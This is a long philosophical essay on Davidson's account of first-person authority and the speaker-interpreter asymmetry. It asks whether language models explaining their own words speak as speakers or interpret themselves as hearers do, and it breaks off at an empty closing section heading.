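# Davidson's speaker-interpreter asymmetry and whether language models know what their own words mean

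## What it is to know what one's own words mean

First-person authority is the special standing of a person's sincere statements about their own present attitudes, which statements about other people's attitudes lack. If Ana says she believes it will rain, hearers normally take her word for it, but if Ben says that Ana believes it, they may ask how he knows. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued that this authority comes from language, because a hearer must work out from evidence what a speaker's words mean, while the speaker need not. He made this claim, the speaker-interpreter asymmetry, about human beings. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also answer questions about what they meant, and it is far from clear whether they answer as speakers or by interpreting the text as a hearer would.

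Suppose Ana proposes to meet "biweekly" and Ben asks, "What did you mean by that?" Dictionaries allow both "twice a week" and "every two weeks". Ana replies that she meant every two weeks. She doesn't have to study her own sentence to know this, and Ben would need a special reason to tell her she is wrong. Now suppose a chatbot draws up a gardening schedule with "biweekly" watering, and the user asks it the same question. It answers "every two weeks" just as promptly. But it produced that answer by reading the conversation so far, including its own schedule, and continuing it. Someone else reading the schedule could have made the same guess, perhaps from the kind of plant. Whether the chatbot's answer deserves more weight than that reader's depends on what Ana has that the reader lacks.

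### Radical interpretation

Davidson came to the topic of self-knowledge through the theory of meaning. In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross describes him as asking what knowledge would be enough to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without taking meanings for granted. To answer these questions, Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts with no dictionary and no information about what the speaker believes. He called her task radical interpretation. The stock example comes from his teacher W. V. O. Quine. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language calls out "Gavagai!" The interpreter guesses that the word has to do with rabbits, then watches whether the speaker uses it when other rabbits appear.

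The guess is harder to justify than it looks, because what a person says depends both on what the words mean and on what the person believes. If the interpreter knew that the man believed there was a rabbit in front of him, she could work out the meaning of his shout, and if she knew the meaning, she could work out the belief. At the start she knows neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson started from an attitude he called holding true, which is taking a sentence to be true. An interpreter can detect this attitude before she knows what the sentence means. For example, a man who looks out at the weather, mutters "Es regnet" and goes back for his umbrella evidently holds that sentence true.

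The interpreter can know which sentences a speaker holds true without knowing what he believes. To work out his beliefs, she relies on the principle of charity, a name that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls somewhat misleading, since the principle has nothing to do with kindness. She assumes that his beliefs are largely consistent and that, in plain cases, he believes what she would believe in his place. If a rabbit is in full view, for example, she assumes he believes that there is a rabbit. She may be wrong about any particular belief and can correct the mistake later, but she cannot drop the assumption altogether, because she could not interpret sounds that fit no consistent pattern.

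The interpreter writes down her results in sentences of the form "S is true if and only if p", where S names a sentence of the speaker's language and p states, in the interpreter's own words, the condition under which that sentence is true. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson took this pattern from the logician Alfred Tarski, but used truth to explain meaning, whereas Tarski had relied on translation to define truth.

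A true statement of a sentence's truth condition can fail to give its meaning. Snow is white and grass is green, so "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but the German sentence doesn't mean that grass is green. Davidson replied to this problem that interpreters test whole theories, not single sentences. The theory has to derive a truth condition for every sentence of the language from a limited list of words and rules. An interpreter who pairs "Schnee" with grass will soon meet a German who points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee", and the error will affect every other sentence that contains the word.

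When the interpreter's language is also the speaker's, the pattern yields sentences that look empty: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Philosophers call this disquotation, because the right-hand side repeats the sentence without its quotation marks. Davidson's argument for the asymmetry depends on who can safely state meanings this way.

Even two English speakers cannot take it for granted that they mean the same things by the same words. Strictly, Davidson's interpreter studies one person over one stretch of time, and so studies an idiolect, the language of that speaker, which may differ from the dictionary's. Suppose Ana's sister has always used "biweekly" to mean twice a week. Then when she says "We meet biweekly", her sentence is true if and only if she and her friends meet twice a week. On this view, German or English is something like a smooth curve drawn through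 many idiolects. Davidson concluded that "interpretation is domestic as well as foreign". Ben therefore interprets Ana too, though he has far more evidence than the linguist in the rabbit example.

### What first-person authority amounts to

Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, a collection that opens with his 1984 essay on the subject, starts from the observation that hearers presume a speaker is right when she says she has a belief, hope, desire or intention. They do not presume this when she describes other people's attitudes. He set aside pains and other sensations and concentrated on belief. A speaker who claims to have noticed that the house is on fire has special authority on whether she believes it is burning, but not on whether it is. Whether the fire caused her belief in the right way is a mixed question, on which her word carries some weight but is not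 decisive.

The presumption of authority can fail, because people deceive themselves and others sometimes have evidence that overturns what a person says about her own mind. Davidson nevertheless thought she never loses her special claim to be right about it. He contrasted her with an eyewitness, whose testimony people discount once they learn he is short-sighted.

Writers on the topic often run several ideas together under the one word "authority". Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, separates these:

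- Epistemic privilege: what I believe about my own mind has a better chance of being knowledge than what I believe about yours.
- Peculiar method: I reach my beliefs about my own mind in a way that only I can use.
- Authority: when I speak about my own mind, my statement has a standing that my statements about your mind lack, so that hearers owe it a deference they do not owe the others.

A person may have a way of learning about their own mind that no one else can use, may know their mind better than others do, and may deserve deference when they speak about it, but none of these entails another. A method that only I can use might be a poor one. Doyle says introspection could be like an unreliable witness who will only speak to you. People could also know their own minds better than others do without a special method. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that people learn about their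 own minds as they learn about others', by noticing what they say and do, and merely get more chances to look. Philosophers often associate Ludwig Wittgenstein with the view that statements about one's own mind do not express knowledge at all, yet hearers are right to defer to them.

The first two claims have sceptics. Winokur (2022), in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, counts Alison Gopnik, Peter Carruthers and Quassim Cassam among those who deny that people have any privileged and peculiar knowledge of attitudes such as belief. If they are right, authority could still exist as a feature of how people treat one another's statements. Direct self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own attitudes or meanings that one does not infer from evidence about oneself. Privileged access is a way of finding out about one's own states that is more reliable than any way open to an outsider with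 the same evidence and resources. Direct knowledge need not come from privileged access, since an outsider who reasons carefully might be more reliable about a person's states than someone who knows them directly.

Doyle's distinctions raise a doubt about a step on Davidson's first page. Davidson writes that if someone can speak with special authority, "the status of one's knowledge must somehow accord", and he therefore expects an explanation of authority in speech to largely explain self-knowledge too. But an argument could establish that hearers must presume speakers to be right without establishing whether, or how, speakers know their own minds. Most of the disagreement about Davidson's account is over whether it explains knowledge of one's own mind or only why hearers must presume it.

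The strength of the presumption also matters. A weak one applies to ordinary testimony too. If a friend says that the train is not running, or that a third person is upset, you may believe him unless you have a reason not to. Doyle's examples suggest a stronger presumption. Suppose he tells you that your mutual friend Tom is upset because the Houston Astros lost. If you know that Tom has no interest in baseball, you have enough reason to reject the claim. But suppose Doyle tells you that he wants a cup of coffee, and you know that he does not drink coffee. Doyle argues that you should still take him at his word unless you also have grounds for some explanation of how he went wrong, such as that he is drunk or pretending in order to fit in.

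Doyle concedes that intuitions may clash over this. He hypothesizes that whenever it seems reasonable to reject such a statement, there will also be evidence for an explanation. The hypothesis is hard to test because evidence that someone is wrong about her own mind usually suggests why she is wrong.

"Knowing what a word means", like "authority", covers several different things. One is using the word correctly, and another is being able to explain it. Most English speakers use "the" correctly, but hardly any of them could explain what it contributes to a sentence. A third is not having to work the meaning out, which concerns how a person comes by the meaning and has little to do with how well she uses or explains the word. Suppose someone finds a note she wrote ten years ago that says "ask M. about the blue one". She didn't have to work out what it meant when she wrote it, but now she may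 have to puzzle over it like anybody else, even if she eventually gets it right.

Davidson allowed that people are sometimes in that position even about their present thoughts, but he regarded such cases as exceptions. He repeats the story of a little girl who, told to be sure of her meaning before she spoke, asked, "How can I know what I think till I see what I say?" Fricke raises a more serious worry in *Davidson y la autoridad de la primera persona*, arguing that Davidson treats using one's words correctly as if it were the same as knowing what they mean. A defender can answer that correct use is itself a kind of knowledge, but must then explain why that kind of knowledge should give a speaker any authority about what she believes.

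### Language models as speakers

A language model is an artificial neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic operation. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each possible next token it computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of that token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", it might give the highest probability to "be". What it computes depends on its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in the network. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, until the predictions are good. Posttraining then adjusts them further with example conversations and human rankings of answers, which turns a system that merely continues text into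 an assistant that replies to people.

In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The model reads the conversation so far, called the context, and computes probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities (sampling), adds it to the context and runs the model again. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that the user's words and the model's own earlier words pass through the same weights. When the gardener asks what "biweekly" meant, the software adds the question to the context and runs the model as before, with no separate step for looking up what the earlier word meant.

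The model still has more to go on than the passer-by with the schedule. At every step, a mechanism called attention brings forward information that the network computed at earlier positions, some of which never appears in the text. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers found that an internal feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. So there can be a fact about what a model was aiming at, and a later explanation can get it right or wrong. Whether the model's explanations draw on such facts is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test by checking whether a model predicts its own behavior better than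 another model can.

It is also unclear what "the model" refers to when people say that it explained itself. The weights are the simplest candidate, but they don't change during a conversation, and the same weights serve vast numbers of conversations and behave very differently across them. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a provider may send successive turns of one conversation to machines in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip handles many conversations at once. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people are talking to a virtual entity that belongs to a thread of conversation. Of the candidates already proposed, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.

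They also take seriously the character that training instils, a helpful assistant with a steady manner and values. Their evidence includes a study in which researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity. In all three, the activity varied mainly along a scale from roles close to the default assistant to fantastical ones, so the character appears to correspond to something in the network. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that users feel able to recognise Claude by its behaviour without ever having distinguished a model from a conversation.

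Asking the model does not help identify the speaker. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, and *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training with five different accounts of what "I" refers to, including the weight file, the instance and the whole family of models. If training can supply the answer, a model's use of "I" is weak evidence about who is speaking.

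The choice affects whose word is being explained. Suppose one model writes "biweekly", the provider switches the conversation to a different model, and the gardener then asks what the word meant. If the speaker is the thread, as Chalmers holds, the speaker is explaining its own word. Beckmann and Butlin would say that a new mind has taken over and had to rebuild its internal states from the transcript. On their view, the answer comes from an interpreter in much the same position as Ben.

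## Davidson's argument and the sentence "Wagner died happy"

Whether a chatbot's explanation of "biweekly" deserves the same weight as Ana's depends on where Ana's authority comes from. In his 1984 essay "First Person Authority", Davidson complained that other philosophers had either denied that people have such authority or merely redescribed it. His explanation starts from the sentence "Wagner died happy", and he designed it to avoid both faults.

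### The answers Davidson rejected

The traditional view is that people know their own thoughts by looking inward. Davidson quickly dismisses this view because it does not explain why anyone should see better when inspecting his own mind than when inspecting somebody else's.

Ryle thought there was nothing to explain, since people merely get more chances to observe themselves than to observe others. Davidson agreed that people have no special way of knowing their own attitudes, but he thought Ryle was mistaken to conclude that they have no special authority either, since the authority might come from somewhere else. He also thought Ryle was wrong about the facts, because people seldom consult evidence about what they believe, even when they have plenty.

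Wittgenstein had noticed this. I judge whether another person is picturing something red by what he says and does, but I judge whether I am without any evidence. Later philosophers said the same of beliefs and desires. Davidson accepted the description but denied that it explains anything. A hunch has no evidence to attack, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy than an observation.

His main complaint was that the description leads to a new kind of scepticism. The evidence on which we apply a word usually helps to settle which concept it expresses. We call a suitcase heavy after lifting it and a heart heavy without lifting anything, and we conclude that "heavy" has two senses. Now Ben, having seen Ana pack an umbrella, says that she believes it will rain, while Ana says the same of herself without any evidence. A sceptic can ask why we should suppose that "believes" stands for the same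 state when each of them uses it.

The British philosopher Peter Strawson had replied to sceptics that this double use is part of what "believes" means, so anyone who understands the word must accept both uses. A sceptic can answer that this description is correct but gives no reason to think that the double use involves one concept. Richard Rorty instead told a story in which people at first reported their own thoughts by observing their behaviour, just as others did. They then found that they could report their thoughts without observing their behaviour, and that these reports explained their actions better than other people's reports could, so deferring to them became a convention. Davidson replied that a sceptic would describe the same events as the discovery that the two sorts of report concern different things.

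Davidson found more promise in Sydney Shoemaker's suggestion that the presumption of correctness attaches to a class of statements rather than to a kind of knowledge. But Shoemaker could not pick out the class without saying that it contains the statements hearers treat as authoritative. Davidson still took the shift from knowledge to utterances as his starting point.

### The argument step by step

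Suppose a man says, "I believe Wagner died happy." One could compare his claim with someone else's claim, "He believes Wagner died happy", but then one would first have to show that the two sentences have the same content. Davidson avoids this problem by keeping to a single utterance and asking why the speaker and the hearer have different assurance that it is true. He then drops "I believe" and considers the plain sentence "Wagner died happy". Someone who says this sincerely expresses a belief without mentioning one, and the hearer has to get from the sentence to the belief. The argument then runs:

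1. The speaker holds the sentence "Wagner died happy" true when he utters it, and both he and the hearer know this.
2. Anyone who knows that he holds the sentence true, and also knows what he meant by it, knows which belief he expressed.
3. The speaker knows what he meant by it, and the hearer knows that he knows.
4. So the speaker knows what he believes, while the hearer may not.
5. Step 3 is more than a convenient assumption. A hearer has to infer what a speaker's words mean, and can do so only by presuming that the speaker generally knows what he means. The speaker makes no such inference.
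6. There is therefore a presumption that a speaker who knows he holds a sentence true knows what he believes.

In steps 1 and 3, Davidson deliberately gives the speaker and the hearer the same knowledge, because an argument that gave the speaker more would assume the difference it was meant to explain. The difference appears only at step 4. The hearer can know that the speaker knows what he meant without knowing it himself, just as you can know that your neighbour knows the code to her front door without knowing the code.

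The first four steps show only that *if* a speaker knows what he means, he knows what he believes. Step 5 has to give the reason for granting that he knows what he means. Davidson says a hearer relies on such things as the speaker's actions and other words, his education, birthplace, wit and profession, and the objects around him. She may use all this without noticing and be right every time, but the inference would be difficult if she had to spell it out. The speaker keeps some of the same things in mind, since it is up to him to make himself understood, but he "cannot wonder whether he generally means what he says".

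None of this makes the speaker infallible. Davidson writes that neither party knows "in a special or mysterious way" what the speaker's words mean, and that both can be wrong. What a speaker's words mean depends partly on the clues he has given, or has good reason to think the hearer has. Suppose Ana's colleagues use "biweekly" only for twice a week. If she knows this and gives no sign that she is using the word differently, she can be wrong about what she told them. People can also have beliefs they don't know about. Davidson accepted Freud's idea of unconscious attitudes, and remarked that psychoanalysts often treat a patient's recovery of authority over an attitude as the only solid evidence that he had it before.

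Step 1 raises a harder problem, because knowing that one holds a sentence true is already knowing something about one's own attitudes. Davidson conceded that speakers must have an advantage here too, but he left it out of the explanation for fear of arguing in a circle. Gildenhuys (2006), in *Interpreting the Self*, argues that the speaker's advantage lies precisely in knowing what one holds true. In her view, the asymmetry about meaning works in theory but does not fit communities that share linguistic conventions. Ben rarely has trouble understanding the words "It will rain", but he may not know whether Ana holds them true.

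That is a fair description of most conversations, but a philosopher who starts from Ana's knowledge of what she holds true has assumed a large piece of self-knowledge and still has to explain how she comes by it. Davidson's version leaves this unexplained too. If his argument works, it explains only how someone who already knows that she accepts a sentence also knows which belief it expresses. According to Gross, the American philosophers Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig make a similar objection, that an advantage in knowing meanings gives an advantage in knowing beliefs only if there are further asymmetries.

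### Two strangers without a common language

To show why hearers must presume that speakers know what they mean, Davidson imagines two people who speak unrelated languages, know nothing of each other's, and have to learn to communicate on their own. One talks and the other tries to understand. It makes no difference whether the speaker uses his native language, since he has no interest in preparing the listener to talk to his compatriots. The best he can do for her is to apply a limited stock of distinguishable sounds consistently to things and situations he thinks she can see.

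Suppose the speaker says "kel" whenever he holds up a fish. After a dozen fish, the listener concludes that "kel" means fish. If he then says it of a wet stone in poor light, she can count that as a mistake, because it doesn't fit the earlier pattern. But nothing could make it true that "kel" means stone and he has been misapplying it to fish all along, because this language has no dictionary and nobody else has ever heard it.

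He might also say "kel" of fish, stones and the moon in no order that she can discover. She still couldn't conclude that he was usually wrong about what "kel" means, because it would not yet mean anything. So Davidson says it makes no sense here to ask whether the speaker is generally getting things wrong. If the speaker isn't interpretable, Davidson says, we can say if we please that he doesn't know what his words mean, but if he is, his words generally mean what he intends them to mean. The presumption that he knows what he means is "built into the nature of interpretation".

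The example removes everything that usually lets us accuse people of misusing words. A man who says that his neighbour "flaunts" the parking rules has made a mistake in English, as any dictionary will confirm. To extend the result to him, Davidson needs his view that a hearer always interprets an idiolect, which he later defended with malapropisms. On this view, a mistake about English need not be a mistake about what the speaker himself means. Someone who thinks that the community settles what a speaker's words mean will reply that the example of the two strangers shows only that speakers have authority about what they mean where there is no community.

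### Arthritis, water and "Knowing One's Own Mind"

The American philosopher Tyler Burge held a view of this kind, and Davidson answered him in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) with an example about himself. Until recently, he says, he had believed that "arthritis" applied only to joint inflammation caused by calcium deposits. In fact it covers any joint inflammation, including gout. Suppose that he and his friend Arthur, who knows the correct meaning, both tell Smith that Carl has arthritis. On Burge's account, they mean the same thing and express the same belief. But then anyone who only partly understands the public meaning of a word also only partly understands what he believes when he uses it, and Burge thought such partial understanding was common.

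Davidson sees that this would seriously compromise first-person authority, and he rejects it. If Smith described the case to a doctor by telephone, he could not just report that both men believe Carl has arthritis. He would have to add that one of them thinks calcium deposits must be the cause. Davidson thinks this shows that the two men have different thoughts, but he admits that Burge could call the shorter report correct but misleading. The example therefore doesn't settle the matter, and Davidson relies instead on the claim that what a person believes about one thing depends on what else he believes.

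The other threat came from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a different liquid looks and behaves just like water. Davidson calls it twater. A woman on Earth and her exact physical double on Twin Earth each look at a glass and say, "Here's a glass of water." The first is talking about water and the second about twater, because each learned the word from the liquid around her. Neither can tell which liquid she learned it from, so it seems that neither knows what she means.

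Davidson accepted that the history of a person's words helps to fix what they mean. Without this connection between history and meaning, he thought, nobody could work out what anyone else meant. If the sight of the moon, and nothing else, causes a person to hold a certain sentence true, that sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". But he denied that this prevents people from knowing what they themselves mean. If you ask either woman what she means by "water", she will answer "water" and be right, because the word in her answer has the same history as the word she is explaining.

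Davidson argued that the apparent threat comes from picturing a thought as an object before the mind. If that were right, a person would have to know everything about the object to be sure which thought she was having, and nobody knows everything about any object. Once we give up the inner objects, we can say that her surroundings help determine what she thinks without concluding that she has to investigate them to know what she thinks.

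This answers an objection to self-knowledge but doesn't yet explain where self-knowledge comes from. Twin Earth also shows that knowing what one means may require little. Davidson counts each woman as knowing what she means, even though neither could tell water from twater if she were shown both.

### What explains the presumption?

At the end of the 1987 essay, Davidson says that a speaker cannot be wrong most of the time about the use of her own words, and he gives two reasons. The first is that her words get their meaning from whatever she regularly applies them to. The second is that hearers would have nothing to interpret unless they could presume that she knows what she means. His readers disagree about which reason explains why she cannot be wrong most of the time.

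William Child (2007), in *Davidson on first person authority and knowledge of meaning*, gives an externalist reading based on what causes a speaker to use her words. Suppose a woman regularly says "heron" when she sees herons. On this reading, the birds that cause her to use the word also make it mean heron. If someone asks her what it means, she can point to a heron. The habit that gave the word its meaning also guides her answer, so her explanations of her words could not differ from their actual meanings on a large scale.

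In *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* (2021), Ali Hossein Khani argues instead for a transcendental reading. A transcendental argument starts from an evident fact and infers what must be true for that fact to be possible. Here, the fact is that people interpret one another, which they could not do unless speakers were mostly right about what they mean. Khani adds a regress argument to explain why this knowledge cannot come from interpretation. If a speaker had to interpret her words before she could mean anything by them, she would have to interpret the interpretation as well, and would never arrive at a settled meaning for a hearer to find. Davidson wrote in 1993 that one can give no content to the idea of interpreting one's own words.

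One of Hossein Khani's several objections to the externalist reading concerns two learners who pick up "table" from the same tables. The same things have caused both to use the word, yet each knows what she herself means in a way that the other does not. He concludes that causes the two share cannot explain a difference between them. The externalist reading remains defensible, because a defender of Child can answer that the first learner's applications of the word fix what she means, whatever the second learner does, so their agreement is only a coincidence.

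Hossein Khani's next, more fundamental objection is that the externalist must explain how a speaker knows what her words mean, and it is doubtful that she has direct knowledge of what causes her to use them. Child could reply that the causes fix what her words mean whether or not she knows them. That would explain why she is mostly right about her meanings, but not why being right amounts to knowing. Hossein Khani also points out that causes are not enough for meaning. A trainer can get a parrot to say "cat" whenever a cat appears, but the parrot doesn't mean cat. A competent speaker can look at a table, say "table" and mean chair, provided that she has given her hearer enough clues.

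Child anticipated the transcendental reading and raised three points against it, which Hossein Khani quotes and answers. The first is that Davidson stresses the causes of words, so the externalist reading is true to at least one strand in his work. Hossein Khani replies that this makes the externalist reading at most a rival to the transcendental one.

The second is the most interesting. Child observes that an interpreter could do without the presumption by taking a speaker's words to mean whatever they mean when her neighbours use them. Davidson would call this the wrong way to interpret her, but Child thinks he could do so only by relying on the principle that the causes of her own words determine what they mean. In that case, the principle is what explains the presumption. Hossein Khani answers that causes cannot rule the method out, since the same tables and trees cause her neighbours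 to use the same words. On this account, the method is wrong because a speaker's words mean what she intends a hearer to take them to mean. This is a good reply to Child, but it too relies on a principle about meaning, so it does not explain the presumption by the practice of interpretation alone.

Child's last point is that the presumption needs explaining, so it cannot also be the explanation. Hossein Khani agrees that it needs explaining, and says the explanation is that no one could be interpreted without it. Lepore and Ludwig object to this move. As Gross reports it, their objection is that the fact that interpreters must assume something does not explain why it is true. For example, a codebreaker has to assume that a message makes sense, but her assumption does not explain why it does.

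Davidson's answer depends on his thesis that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything about what a speaker means. If so, someone whom no interpreter could presume to be right would mean nothing, rather than have hidden meanings. The presumption would then be true of all speakers and not just useful to their hearers. But Gross notes that Lepore and Ludwig could find no persuasive argument for the thesis in Davidson's work, and even if we accept it, we learn only that speakers are mostly right. Hossein Khani acknowledges that his reading explains why the asymmetry must exist but not how speakers come to know what they mean, and he thinks the rival readings fail to explain this too. Jacobsen (2009), in *Davidson and first-person authority*, likewise finds that Davidson's account gives speakers "at best, expressive know-how". The argument therefore supports the presumption of authority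 better than it supports direct self-knowledge.

### Four conditions for being in the speaker's position

Davidson never lists what someone must do to occupy the speaker's position, but his argument depends on four things.

Step 2 of the argument requires the speaker to hold sentences true. An actor who says "Wagner died happy" on stage knows what the line means, but nobody learns from it what he believes about Wagner.

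A speaker must also intend her hearer to understand her in a certain way. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson illustrates this with Diogenes, who asks Alexander the Great to stop blocking his sun. Diogenes wants Alexander to move, and perhaps wants to leave posterity a good anecdote, but he can achieve either only by first intending Alexander to take his words as a request to move. That first intention fixes what the words literally mean on that occasion.

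The third condition is consistency. The stranger with the fish could mean something by "kel" only because he used it in a pattern that his listener could find. Occasional mistakes don't violate this condition, and only a speaker who uses words in a pattern can make them.

Finally, she must normally know what she means without relying on inference about herself. Davidson allows exceptions, but he rules out a speaker who always has to work out her own meaning from what she says and does.

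A language model might meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, it might apply "biweekly" consistently, spacing the watering dates two weeks apart wherever it has written the word, but still have to read its own schedule to tell the gardener what it meant.

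## A sentence repeated without understanding: presumption or self-knowledge?

One passage in Davidson's 1984 essay seems to give a simple reason why speakers know what they mean. Davidson writes that a speaker trying to say what his words mean "cannot improve on" repeating them. For example, what he said in uttering "Wagner died happy" is true just in case Wagner died happy. A hearer has no reason to assume that repeating the speaker's words will be her best way of stating what they mean. Many commentators have taken the passage as the core of Davidson's explanation, which would mean that a speaker's authority comes from disquotation.

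### Disquotation as a guarantee

Crispin Wright and Bernhard Thöle both read Davidson this way, according to *Davidson on Self-Knowledge*. To see the appeal, suppose Ben says, "By 'biweekly' Ana means biweekly." The last word belongs to Ben's language, so if he uses it for twice a week and she uses it for every two weeks, he has said something false. But when Ana says, "By 'biweekly' I mean biweekly", both occurrences of the word are hers. Whatever anyone discovers about how she uses it will apply to both, so her statement stays true. In Wright's phrase, Ben's statement, unlike Ana's, is "hostage to the evidence of interpretation". Thöle calls disquotation a "secure method" that the speaker has and the interpreter lacks.

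The guarantee holds even when a speaker behaves very oddly. Hossein Khani borrows an example from Saul Kripke in which a speaker is asked for 57 + 68 and answers "5". Her interpreter might conclude that she never meant plus by "plus". Perhaps she meant quus, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. He would then have to revise his account of her words, but she would have nothing to revise, because "By 'plus' I mean plus" is true when she says it, whichever operation she means.

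Hossein Khani gives the example of someone who knows no Spanish and says, "By 'Está lloviendo' I mean está lloviendo." Her statement is true, and she cannot go wrong by making it, but she has no idea that the words are about rain. Hossein Khani lets her add "in Spanish" to meet the objection that she means nothing by the words because she doesn't speak the language. He also replies that the example is meant to be about someone ignorant of Spanish, because she can do everything that disquotation requires without knowing what the sentence means.

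Ludwig (1994), in *First-Person Knowledge and Authority*, had already noticed that hearers can disquote too. If Ben states the meaning of Ana's sentence in her language instead of his own, he can repeat the sentence as safely as she can. He can do this unless Ana speaks a language that nobody else could speak, and Davidson did not believe in such languages. Ben could even do it without understanding her language. So speakers are not the only ones who can disquote, and disquoting a sentence does not require knowing what it means.

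A defender might reply that parroting a sentence doesn't count as stating what it means. Barry Smith, in *On Knowing One's Own Language*, discusses Lewis Carroll's nonsense line "All mimsy were the borogoves". The linguist James Higginbotham held that an English speaker knows something when she says that this sentence is true if and only if all mimsy were the borogoves. She can tell how its parts fit together and what kind of word each is, and lacks only the meanings of "mimsy" and "borogoves". Smith disagrees, saying that the statement expresses no truth about his language because he cannot tell what Carroll's sentence would mean. In his view, people can disquote only sentences they understand.

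This restores the link between disquotation and knowledge, but as Ludwig points out, the stipulation that only people who understand a sentence can state its meaning presupposes the knowledge that needed explaining. Hossein Khani makes the same complaint about William Child, who wrote in 2013 that *if* I know what my sentence means, I can use it to state its meaning without the risk of error I run with other people's sentences. Child's claim is true, but its "if" clause assumes the knowledge that disquotation was supposed to explain.

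Hossein Khani concludes that the passage about Wagner describes the asymmetry but doesn't explain why speakers can usually do no better than repeat their own sentences, while hearers sometimes have to do better. He thinks Davidson saw this. Davidson had complained that Strawson merely restated the problem, and in 1993 he admitted that his own essay "perhaps did not sufficiently emphasize" how far his solution depended on his theory of meaning. But Ludwig quotes a later essay that points the other way. In it, Davidson says that it makes no sense to suppose he is generally mistaken about what his words mean, and he supports this by disquoting a sentence about the Koh-i-noor diamond. If he did intend disquotation as an explanation, though, the explanation fails.

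A one-line computer program can disquote any sentence. Given a text X, it prints "By 'X' I mean X". The output is never wrong, even if X is Spanish or gibberish. If a language model answers the gardener with "By 'biweekly' I meant biweekly", it has done no more than this program could, so its answer is no evidence that it knows what it meant. The gardener wants to hear "every two weeks" or "twice a week". Neither answer is a disquotation, and either could be wrong, whether it comes from a model or from Ana. Disquotation therefore guarantees only the uninformative answer, and Ana's authority over the informative one must come from something else.

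### Two speakers who share a language

Davidson's explanation of authority depends on a gap between the speaker's knowledge of her words and the hearer's. To test it, Ludwig imagines a case where that gap is very small. He has a twin brother, and the two grew up together, went to the same schools, share most of their interests and spend most of their time together, so each knows the other's idiolect almost perfectly. If authority came only from knowing one's own words better, each twin should know the other's thoughts nearly as well as his own.

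Ludwig knows his own thoughts better than his brother does, because most of them never show in his behaviour, and behaviour is all his brother has to go on. Even when Ludwig says what he thinks, his brother needs some reason to believe that he is sincere, and Ludwig doesn't. In Fricke's version, a Mexican says that there is a tamale seller behind his house. A Spaniard who has never heard of tamales has to find out what the man means before he can know what he believes. Another Mexican understands him at once, but the speaker still knows better than his listener whether he is lying.

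This objection succeeds against the claim that the speaker's advantage in knowing what their words mean explains all of first-person authority. Davidson may not have made that claim, and Ludwig suspects that he thought his explanation was only partial. The twins example is compatible with a partial explanation, because the twins differ over unspoken thoughts and sincerity, which are not matters of what words mean.

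Hossein Khani therefore uses twins whose idiolects are exactly alike, and who each know what the other's words mean. As with his two learners of "table", only the speaker knows without inference what she means. Davidson can reasonably answer that the hearing twin needs grounds for thinking that her sister is still using the words as she does, since the sister might be joking or trying out a new sense. The speaker needs no such grounds. But this only restates what Davidson set out to explain, which is that one twin relies on evidence and the other doesn't.

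Suppose a provider runs two conversations with a language model on the same weights. In one, the model writes a gardener's watering schedule. In the other, her neighbour pastes in the schedule and asks what "biweekly" means. If the speaker is the weights, both conversations have the same speaker. But if each thread of conversation has its own speaker, as Chalmers holds, these are two speakers who start out with exactly the same language. Their languages may come to differ if, for example, the gardener has already mentioned that she waters biweekly, on Mondays and Thursdays. The model may then keep using the word to mean twice a week with her but not with her neighbour.

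We can remove that difference by copying the gardener's entire transcript into the neighbour's conversation, including any hidden instructions and the markers that show who wrote what, and then asking the same question. Because the weights and the text are the same, each possible answer has the same probability in both conversations, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines, so having written the schedule gives the model no advantage in the gardener's conversation.

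Nobody, including Ludwig's brother, could recover Ludwig's unspoken thoughts by rereading his conversation. The second conversation is different because the usual kind of network computes its activity at each position from the text up to that position, so the same weights reading the same transcript compute that activity again. This includes activity that looks rather like an unspoken thought, such as Claude's internal feature for "rabbit", which was active before the word appeared in its couplet.

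The gardener's conversation does have an advantage if the neighbour pastes in only the schedule. It contains her earlier messages, perhaps a remark that she grows cacti, and it may contain reasoning that the model wrote before it answered and that the provider kept from view. This is the sort of advantage Ryle described, and it falls short of privileged access, because an outsider can remove it by obtaining the missing text. (Experiments that compare a model with a different model look for a weaker advantage, because the rival has other weights.)

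It doesn't follow that the model merely interprets itself. An exact duplicate of Ana would also answer "every two weeks", and nobody would conclude that Ana had worked out her meaning from evidence. We can't tell whether a speaker's knowledge is direct by comparing the speaker with a perfect copy. But copying Ana would require a complete scan of her brain, whereas copying the model requires its weights and a text.

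Another possible advantage is commitment. The system in the gardener's conversation may go on to write next month's schedule, and she can hold it to its answer, whereas the one in the neighbour's conversation has made her no promises. Similarly, Ana gives Ben reason to rely on her when she tells him what she meant and then turns up on the right day. Commitment could justify treating the answer in one conversation as decisive from now on. But it concerns how the speaker will go on, while the question was what she meant, which for Davidson depends on her intention when she spoke. So a system could have some of a speaker's standing without knowing its own meaning any better than its copy does.

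### Does the account leave room for direct self-knowledge?

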